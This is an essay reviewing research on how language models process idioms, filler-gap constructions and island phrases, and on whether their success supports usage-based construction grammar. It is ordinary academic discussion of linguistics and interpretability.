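### Do idioms have meaningful parts?

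A model could partly assemble the meaning of an idiom like "spill the beans" from its words, since each word corresponds to part of that meaning. Many linguists have expected such idioms to be more grammatically flexible than idioms like "kick the bucket". "The question was popped by him" can describe a marriage proposal, but "The bucket was kicked by him" only describes a kick. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, tested this expectation with BERT and a newer model of the same type.

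They first measured the similarity S between the model's vector for a sentence with an idiom and its vector for a paraphrase. Then they hid each word j of the idiom in turn and measured the similarity again. The word's contribution was the size of the change:

Δⱼ = |S − S₋ⱼ|

If the similarity is 0.80 for the full idiom and 0.65 with "beans" hidden, "beans" contributes 0.15. The researchers combined the contributions into one score per idiom. To measure flexibility, they calculated how evenly each idiom's uses in a large web corpus were spread over five forms, including the passive and versions with an added adjective.

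The scores matched human ratings only weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.24 across many combinations of model, layer and formula. Their correlation with flexibility was −0.02 among 284 verb-phrase idioms, the kind for which linguists most expect a link. In a set of 90 idioms, human ratings didn't predict flexibility either.

More frequent idioms received lower scores, both from people and from one version of BERT. Mi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that frequent idioms are stored whole. The human result fits this interpretation, but the BERT result is ambiguous, and the other models didn't show the same pattern. The researchers assumed that hiding a word should matter less in an idiom without meaningful parts. But if a model stores "kick the bucket" whole and can retrieve it only when both words are present, hiding "bucket" would remove the figurative meaning altogether and produce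 a high score. BERT might also predict the hidden word, as RoBERTa did in the affinity tests, which would produce a low score for a familiar idiom regardless of how the model represents that idiom.

Mi and colleagues also tracked two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models across 100 training checkpoints each. They measured how closely the vectors for sentences with idioms matched the vectors for paraphrases of those sentences. The influence of frequency, surprisal and the decomposability score all declined at similar rates during training. The study is good evidence against a simple link between whether an idiom's parts are meaningful and how flexible the idiom is, but it doesn't settle how models store idioms.

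### One mechanism for many gaps

The clearest evidence for assembly comes from sentences where a phrase appears away from its usual place, such as "Who did the man like?" Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "like" the gap. Such questions have ordinary meanings, but odd constructions like "The more papers we write" and "happy though we were" also contain gaps. If a model handles all gaps the same way, it has less to store for each of these constructions.

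In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald tested seven constructions with gaps. The table shows five of them, each paired with a similar sentence that has no gap. The word or mark after the arrow is what the model should predict next.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked → . | I know that the man liked → him |
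| Main question | Who did the man like → ? | Did the man like → him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → . | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → . | Actually, the man liked → the boy |

Their method looks for a single direction in the model's activations that controls whether it expects a gap:

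1. They ran the model on a sentence with a gap and recorded its activations at one word in one layer, as a vector s.
2. They ran it on the matching sentence without a gap and recorded the vector b at the same place.
3. They replaced b with b + (s·a − b·a)a, where a is a direction of length 1. If a pointed along the first coordinate, this would copy one number from s into b and leave the rest alone.
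4. They adjusted a until the edit made the model continue the second sentence as if it had a gap. The model itself stayed the same.
5. They applied the same direction to sentences of a different construction.

They measured the effect by comparing the odds of the two continuations before and after the edit. If the odds favor "him" over a full stop by 4 to 1 before the edit, and favor the full stop by 4 to 1 after it, the score is log 4 + log 4, or about 2.8 with natural logarithms.

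Directions learned on some constructions also worked on others, but they had much less effect on two controls. One was subject-verb agreement. The other used sentences that end in a full stop or "him" for a different reason, which is whether the verb takes an object. This second control makes it unlikely that the directions simply make full stops more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned direction can exaggerate an effect, but exaggeration on the training sentences wouldn't explain why the directions also work on other constructions.

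The main results are for Pythia-1.4B, and larger Pythia models behaved similarly. These results favour assembly, but the shared mechanism isn't fully abstract. Transfer was weaker between sentences with "who" and sentences with "what", even within one construction. Directions learned on single-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences.

### Does transfer run from frequent to rare?

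Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald expected models to reuse mechanisms from frequent constructions in rare ones. Rare constructions did tend to benefit more from directions learned from other constructions, but frequent constructions tended only weakly to be better sources of those directions. Relative clauses were the most frequent construction but a poor source, and topicalization was rare but benefited little. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others. This explanation is plausible, but it needs a separate test because the study compared only seven constructions.

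*Filling in the Mechanisms* found the opposite asymmetry in transfer in a model trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM text. On the odds measure, the average score was 7.8 when a direction learned on topicalization was applied to questions, and 6.2 the other way round. Scores within a construction were higher, at about 10. The asymmetry disappeared when the model trained for longer. A human-scale amount of text is apparently enough for a model to learn a partly shared mechanism, but the effect of frequency remains uncertain.

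The mechanism can extend across languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested four models on gaps and two kinds of agreement, using 15 languages in all. Directions learned in one language worked in others, and worked better when the languages' grammars were more similar. This would be unexpected if the models stored a separate pattern for each language.

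### When the gap is blocked

Linguists call patterns that prevent speakers from using a gap islands. "I know what he hates art and loves" sounds wrong because "what" belongs to only one of two joined verb phrases. Yet "I know what he looked down and saw" is acceptable, although its structure seems to be the same. The words in the pattern affect whether a general mechanism can operate, so the case involves both general rules for combining words and knowledge of particular expressions.

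*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared 25 models of up to 9 billion parameters with human ratings of 33 such phrases. For each phrase, it measured how strongly "what", as opposed to "that", made a model expect a gap. The correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across models.

In GPT-2 and two other small models, a direction learned on simple sentences like "I saw what she got" also controlled whether the models predicted a gap after coordinated verbs. Its effect was weaker in phrases where the models assigned a gap low probability. This suggests that the models use the ordinary gap mechanism in these phrases and block it to different degrees.

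To find what causes the blocking, the researchers learned a second direction that separates acceptable phrases like "looked down and saw" from unacceptable ones like "baked cookies and won". It also ordered the phrases in between roughly by the probability the model gave to a gap. They then measured where 100,000 short pieces of text from old books fell along this direction in GPT-2. Phrases like "crept up and stolen" and "sat down to make" fell near the acceptable end, while "meat and bread", "books and papers" and phrases with "or" and "nor" fell near the other end.

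Boguraev and Mahowald propose that GPT-2 represents "and" differently when it links two steps of one event, as in "looked down and saw", than when it only joins items, as in "meat and bread". The first use is much like that of "to" in "sat down to make". They describe this analysis as qualitative and say they can't rule out simpler differences.

A simpler difference in their examples is that the linking word nearly always follows a word like "up", "down" or "in" at the acceptable end, whereas it follows a noun at the other end. GPT-2's activations at "and" contain information about the preceding word, so the direction could separate "down and" from "cookies and" without distinguishing two meanings of "and". Comparing phrases with the same word before "and", such as "went to the shop and bought" and "hates the shop and loves", would help to decide between these explanations. The evidence for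 a shared gap mechanism doesn't depend on the answer.

### Constructions that nobody has traced

No published study appears to trace the added meaning of "let alone", the "way" construction or the caused-motion pattern through a model by editing its activations. *CxMP* covers all three but tests only behaviour. Liu and Wu examined argument structure constructions layer by layer without intervening. The experiments on verb bias changed a preference between two patterns, not the meaning of either. Few of the 140 studies of internal mechanisms that Graichen and colleagues reviewed dealt with phenomena in which syntax and meaning interact. Gomes suggests grammatical constructions as a subject for future work.

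Researchers could use existing methods to learn a direction that distinguishes "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" from the same sentence with "or" instead of "let alone", then apply it to sentences with "much less". If the model stores "let alone" and "much less" separately, the direction should have little effect on these sentences. If it uses a shared mechanism for ranking, the direction should change which rock the model treats as harder to lift.

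Researchers would need two comparisons to determine how a model represents the caused-motion pattern. If a direction for this pattern in the model's activations worked with new verbs, that would show that the model represents the pattern separately from any one verb. If the direction also affected resultatives like "hammered the metal flat", the model would probably be building both patterns from a shared representation of causation.

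## Whether the findings support construction grammar

Finding a direction for the caused-motion pattern would show how one model handles "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino". It would take a further argument to conclude anything about English speakers, or about which theory of grammar is right. Several linguists think that language models already support such an argument, which runs roughly like this:

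1. Language models start with no rules of grammar, and with no wall between a dictionary of words and a syntax that combines them.
2. After training, they know constructions of every size, from single words to sentence patterns.
3. They learn these from usage alone, which means from examples of language that people have produced.
4. Constructions learned from usage are therefore enough for language, and nobody needs to assume an innate grammar.

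Goldberg (2024) comes closest to giving the whole argument in *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, which lists parallels between language models and people as she describes them. Next-word training makes a model conform to the conventions of its text, much as speakers conform to those of their community. When many different words could come next, the model has reached an open slot, and the likely words show what can fill it. Attention connects words that are far apart, as working memory does in people.

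Steven Piantadosi made the case against the rival Chomskyan approach in a 2024 chapter, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) is a reply to an earlier version of the chapter. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) add that even the models' failures to follow strict rules may count in the models' favour.

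### Starting without rules

Nobody programs English grammar into a language model, but every learner needs inductive biases, or preferences for some generalisations over others, because any set of examples fits many different rules. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, mention two that seem to suit language. One is information locality, a preference for patterns in which words that help predict each other are close together. The other is low sensitivity, a preference for patterns in which changing a small part of the input rarely changes the output.

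The training task also affects what models learn, even when the training data is the same. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which recurrent networks learned to turn statements into questions. The networks picked up a rule based on word order instead of sentence structure. In 2025, other researchers used the same data with a more realistic training task, and their models learned the structural rule.

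Researchers disagree about whether such biases amount to a built-in grammar. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz call them domain-specific because they belong to particular architectures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that by that standard every learner would be domain-specific. In the usual sense, a bias is specific to language if it only helps with learning language, and the same kinds of network also learn many other things. This seems right, but it defends only part of the first premise. The models learned without an innate grammar but with helpful built-in biases, and nobody has shown that people have the same kind.

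In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's biases fit human language by training models on versions of English altered in ways that no human language resembles, for example by shuffling the words. According to Futrell and Mahowald, every altered version was harder to learn than English, which suggests that a general learner can have biases that suit real languages. They also note that a model can be informative even if it can learn impossible languages, since people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real language.

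A language model has a list of fixed vectors for word pieces and a separate set of weights for combining them, which looks a little like a dictionary and a grammar. But this split doesn't match the division between words and syntax that construction grammarians reject, because models assemble many ordinary words from pieces in their early layers and appear to retrieve some idioms there too.

A model that starts without rules could still learn them. The cognitive scientist Tom McCoy argues that language models might succeed because they have learned the kind of structure that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald say that if models turned out to have learned such structure, it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics. The shared mechanism for gaps in questions, relative clauses and other patterns would fit that idea, but it would also fit a network of closely related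 constructions.

### Form without meaning

A model that has learned only a construction's form hasn't learned the construction. This weakens much of the evidence for the second premise, because models generally pass tests of form long before tests of meaning.

Goldberg's own evidence comes from questioning GPT-4 in March 2023. The model correctly explained "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino" and "3 computers ago". She doubted that its training text explained these phrases, because readers don't need the explanation. But linguists, including Goldberg, have been explaining the cappuccino sentence in print since the 1990s, so the training text may have included their explanations.

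Goldberg's better example is "I'm officially 'slows down at all of the yellow traffic lights' years old", in which a whole phrase replaces a number. She and a colleague had found that phrases used like single words suggest a familiar situation and often sound witty. GPT-4 correctly interpreted the sentence and identified the humour. This is good evidence that the model could interpret an unusual combination, though Goldberg tried each prompt only once.

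Goldberg also gave GPT-4 a variant of a well-known riddle. In the original, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because "he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Goldberg's version said outright that the surgeon was the boy's adoptive father, but GPT-4 still answered "adopted mother". Two of her colleagues made the same kind of error. A familiar form can apparently lead both people and models to a familiar interpretation, and something similar may explain why GPT-4o misread "I bought the apples fresh".

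The second premise is therefore much more likely to hold for large models than for small ones, and more likely to hold for ordinary instances of a construction than for sentences that only look like them.

### When a failure counts in a model's favour

Many researchers have treated rule-following as the mark of real linguistic knowledge. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 79 researchers in which 87 percent thought language models weren't compositional enough and 39 percent thought explicit symbolic rules were necessary.

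Weissweiler and colleagues reply that people don't follow such rules either. For example, green tea is more yellow than green. One published test relied on the rule that "X is more Y than Z" always implies "Z is less Y than X". The rule holds for "Anne is more cheerful than Bob", but not for "Anne is more cheerful than careful". Another test, COGS, required models to move freely from "Jane gave the cake to John" to "Jane gave John the cake". A speaker who did this with every verb would also produce the ungrammatical "Explain him the problem".

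Construction grammarians describe knowledge of language as a network of hundreds of thousands of constructions, whose slots limit what can fill them. In "X is the new Y", for example, X must now have the cultural role that Y used to have. A rule requiring only that X and Y be nouns would allow both "Orange is the new black" and "Orange is the new oil", but only the first works.

A model's failure supports construction grammar only when people fail in the same way. Weissweiler and colleagues include this condition, and the argument depends on it. Without it, a construction grammarian could count every success as a learned construction and every failure as evidence that the model rightly doesn't rely on rules. A model that avoids "said him something" meets the condition because people avoid it too. GPT-4o's errors on look-alikes mostly don't meet it, because people made far fewer of them. GPT-5.4's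 failure to extend the restriction on words like "asleep" to invented adjectives doesn't meet it either, because people did extend it.

The "reversal curse" is a harder case. Models trained on "A is B" are often unreliable at inferring "B is A". Weissweiler and colleagues suggest that the models have correctly learned that reversing a sentence often changes its meaning. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from its reverse. But "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "The capital of Peru is Lima" state the same fact, and someone who knows one can usually supply the other. The explanation would be convincing if models failed mainly on sentences like the one about illness.

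The three linguists also object to the inference tests often used to measure meaning. Someone who hears "The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed" looks for a sensible reading, perhaps that the doctors disagree, rather than calling it a contradiction. Some of the models' wrong answers about constructions may be similarly reasonable readings. This can't explain the whole gap between models and people on the look-alikes, because people answered the same questions.

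### Usage without conversation

Goldberg puts ChatGPT's training text at 300 billion words, at least 3,000 times what a child probably hears by the age of 13. Generative linguists usually argue that children hear too little to learn grammar from examples, and a model that learns from so much more text doesn't refute that. A single successful model would refute the stronger claim that no learner of any kind could acquire a grammar without innate rules, however much text it had.

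Models trained on about as much text as a person encounters provide evidence relevant to construction grammar. They learned the form of "a beautiful five days" without direct examples, and the form of "let alone" from fewer than 300 instances. So far, however, these models have mostly shown knowledge of form, while the models that clearly learned what "let alone" means were trained on billions of words.

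ChatGPT also learned from human judgments. People ranked possible answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they were, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. Goldberg compares this to Grice's idea that speakers cooperate. She notes that a model with 1.3 billion parameters and this extra training outperformed one with 175 billion parameters without it. But that comparison measured answer quality, so it doesn't show that the extra training taught the model any constructions.

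For many construction grammarians, "usage" means much more than text. In *No usage-based linguistics without language use* (2026), Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues accept that models provide evidence for how heavily languages rely on recurrent, fixed patterns, but argue that models' lack of interaction severely limits what researchers can learn from them about how people use language.

In *Humans learn language from situated communicative interactions. What about machines?* (2024), Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke point out that children learn language from exchanges with people who want something, in a place that both can see. When a parent holds up a jug and asks, "Do you want some more?", the jug helps the child guess the meaning, and the parent's next move shows whether the guess was right. They argue that a model trained on text has to reconstruct meaning from which words appear near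 each other, and that this helps to explain why it needs so much data. They propose training artificial agents through conversations about a shared scene instead.

Goldberg agrees that people learning a language need a situation and a sense of what the speaker intends. She says that nobody could learn a new language just by listening to the radio, even for a billion years. She had privately doubted that a model trained only on text would ever pass for a person, but ChatGPT changed her mind.

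The models' success is awkward support for Goldberg's usage-based theory, because she holds that working out other people's intentions is central to how children learn constructions. If a model learned constructions without working out intentions, that would show that text contains more information than she had expected. It wouldn't confirm her account of children, and could even suggest that the social part is less necessary than she thought.

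Futrell and Mahowald find the objection about interaction persuasive but regard it as a limit of current research. They expect linguists to study AI agents that have tasks to complete and people to talk to. Such agents would be closer to what Bunzeck and colleagues want. But today's agents learn most of their language from text before they start to interact, whereas a child learns language while interacting.

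### The model as learner and as record

Some of these objections are weaker if the model isn't meant to resemble a child. Rozner and colleagues note that most researchers treat a language model as a simulated learner, but they themselves treat RoBERTa as a record of the language's statistics, an estimate of how likely each word is in each context. They ask whether the language people hear and read contains enough information to reveal constructions, regardless of who or what is learning.

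For example, they masked 99 comparatives in sentences like "The better your distribution, the more constructions it will encode" and looked at the words RoBERTa predicted as likely replacements. In 98 cases, at least 99 percent of these words were comparatives. The statistics of English evidently show that this slot is restricted to comparatives, even if no child learns the restriction from them.

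| Objection | If the model stands in for a learner | If the model is a record of usage |
|---|---|---|
| It read far more than a child hears | Serious | Minor, since more text makes a better record, though not of speech to children |
| RoBERTa sees the words on both sides of a gap | Serious, since listeners hear words in order | None |
| Its biases may differ from people's | Serious | Matters for phrases that are rare or absent in the text |
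| It learned without conversation | Serious | Partly serious, since the record omits the situations in which people spoke |
| It may know only the form | Serious | Serious for claims about meaning |

Rozner and colleagues add that children can partly make up for hearing less language by asking questions and trying things out, whereas a model passively receives its text.

However, the two ways of using a model are hard to separate. When GPT-BERT predicts the second noun in a "noun upon noun" phrase that never occurred in its training text, a literal record of that text could not supply the answer. The prediction comes from the model's own generalisation, and so from its biases. Those biases therefore also affect the results of a researcher who wants only the statistics of the language.

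A model treated as a record can show that constructions are learnable from usage in principle, but not that people learn them that way. Rozner and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't arguing for construction grammar over its rivals.

Misra and Mahowald's experiment has the same limit, although they treated their models as learners. Models trained without phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned the pattern, partly from phrases like "a few days". A construction grammarian can attribute this to related constructions supporting each other in a network. Someone who derives rare patterns from more general rules can say that the models learned those rules from phrases like "a few days". Misra and Mahowald acknowledge that their result fits both theories.

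Accuracy fell considerably without examples of the pattern itself. This is some evidence that the pattern is learned from those examples, since the drop would be surprising if the pattern followed automatically from the rest of English. But a defender of general rules could reply that learners need a few examples to confirm that the language allows the combination.

Construction grammar's flexibility makes it hard to test. Weissweiler and colleagues write that the theory can allow rule-like constructions "as a limiting case", so if researchers found a perfectly general rule inside a model, a construction grammarian could call it a very schematic construction. Rozner and colleagues mention a recent debate about whether the theory can be proved wrong. A finding strongly supports a theory only if the theory could not easily have explained the opposite finding, and few experiments on language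 models have met that standard.

### Writing the constructions down

A language model doesn't list the constructions it has learned. Van Eecke and Beuls (2026), in *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora*, describe a program that does. The program learns constructions from sentences in which annotators have marked who did what to whom and a parser has marked the grammatical structure.

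One of their examples is "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories". From this sentence, the program builds three constructions and links them:

- one that recognises the verb "tell" as a word that can describe an event
- one that matches a subject, a verb and two noun phrases, and assigns the roles of speaker, hearer and thing said, without mentioning "tell"
- one that identifies the event as passing on information, as opposed to telling two things apart

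The program can then interpret "First, Moses told the people every command in the law", which has the same pattern but different nouns. If another sentence would produce an existing construction, the program reuses that construction and counts how often each link occurs. It can later connect the second construction to "give" or "show".

Van Eecke and Beuls applied the method to 154,391 English sentences and obtained 40,688 constructions. More than half, 22,568, were argument structure constructions. Almost half of all the constructions occurred only once. This uneven distribution is typical of words, and it held even for the argument structure constructions, which contain no particular words.

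They also trained a grammar on all but 1,000 of the sentences and tested it on those 1,000. Of the words the grammar assigned to roles, 76.15 percent were correct (precision), and it found 76.36 percent of the words it should have assigned (recall). The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, was 76.25. They present this as a baseline, obtained without tuning for the task.

Anyone can look up a verb's preferences in the grammar. It links the double-object pattern to "give" 650 times and to "tell" 128 times, but never to "explain" or to "tell" in the sense of "distinguish". Van Eecke and Beuls suggest that the pattern, not the verb, may therefore supply the meaning of transfer in "tell someone something". The counts fit the lexical view equally well, because "tell" could have two meanings that require different patterns, and the annotators had already separated those meanings by hand.

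The grammar is far easier to inspect than a neural network, and it connects form to meaning explicitly. But it wasn't learned from usage alone. The parser provides categories such as noun phrase, annotators provide the meanings, and the program always builds the same three types of construction. The program also doesn't take part in conversations. Van Eecke and Beuls say that earlier programs that learned through situated communication produced grammars with very limited coverage. This method works at a larger scale by giving up the kind of learning they had argued for.

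More surprisingly, the grammar does not capture the motion in "The teacher shouted the children into a queue", the kind of sentence Goldberg used to argue for constructions. The annotation scheme attaches every event to a word, so it has no label for meaning that only the pattern contributes. Van Eecke and Beuls hope that newer annotation schemes will fix this.

### A middle position and its critics

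*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) rejects the view that language models don't really learn language, or that it wouldn't matter to linguists if they did. It also rejects the opposite extreme, that the models' success makes linguistic theory unnecessary. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* replies to the 25 commentaries on the article.

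Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models don't refute innate biases but do undermine the view that these biases must be absolute and specific to language. They also think the models' success should increase confidence in theories based on usage and word distributions. A connectionist of the 1980s, who believed that networks could learn language from examples, could feel vindicated by today's models. For a generative linguist to feel the same, there would have to be evidence that the models had learned generative structures, not just that they succeed. Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that this success proves either side right. By their argument, connectionists deserve more credit than construction grammarians, given Goldberg's own doubts before ChatGPT.

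Some generative linguists don't accept that this is a middle position. Rawski and Heinz write that by the end of the article "the sheep becomes a wolf". Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language relies on hierarchical structures built in the mind. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as a child who hears only sounds can learn grammar. That is a good answer to the claim that models can't have hierarchical structures, but experiments like those on gaps have to test whether they do.

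Lidz and Howitt raise a more difficult objection in *LLMs are not children* (2026). They argue that models explain less than formal theory does about what human languages are like and how children's language develops.

Construction grammarians attribute the features that languages share to the functions of constructions and to general limits on thinking. Training a model on English doesn't test this explanation, because the model learns whatever patterns English happens to have. Experiments with impossible languages come closer, but they measure what models learn easily and don't show why languages developed as they did.

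Models yield predictions that can be tested on children. Misra and Kim's models extended the invented verb "pilk" to a new pattern more readily after some sentences than after others. If children did the same, the result would support the view that they learn from usage, because the prediction could have failed. It would also be evidence about children themselves, which experiments on models alone cannot provide.

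In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how well they conform to a particular theory. He is criticising generative linguists who dismiss the models, but the criticism applies equally to those who welcome them because they seem to work as construction grammar describes.
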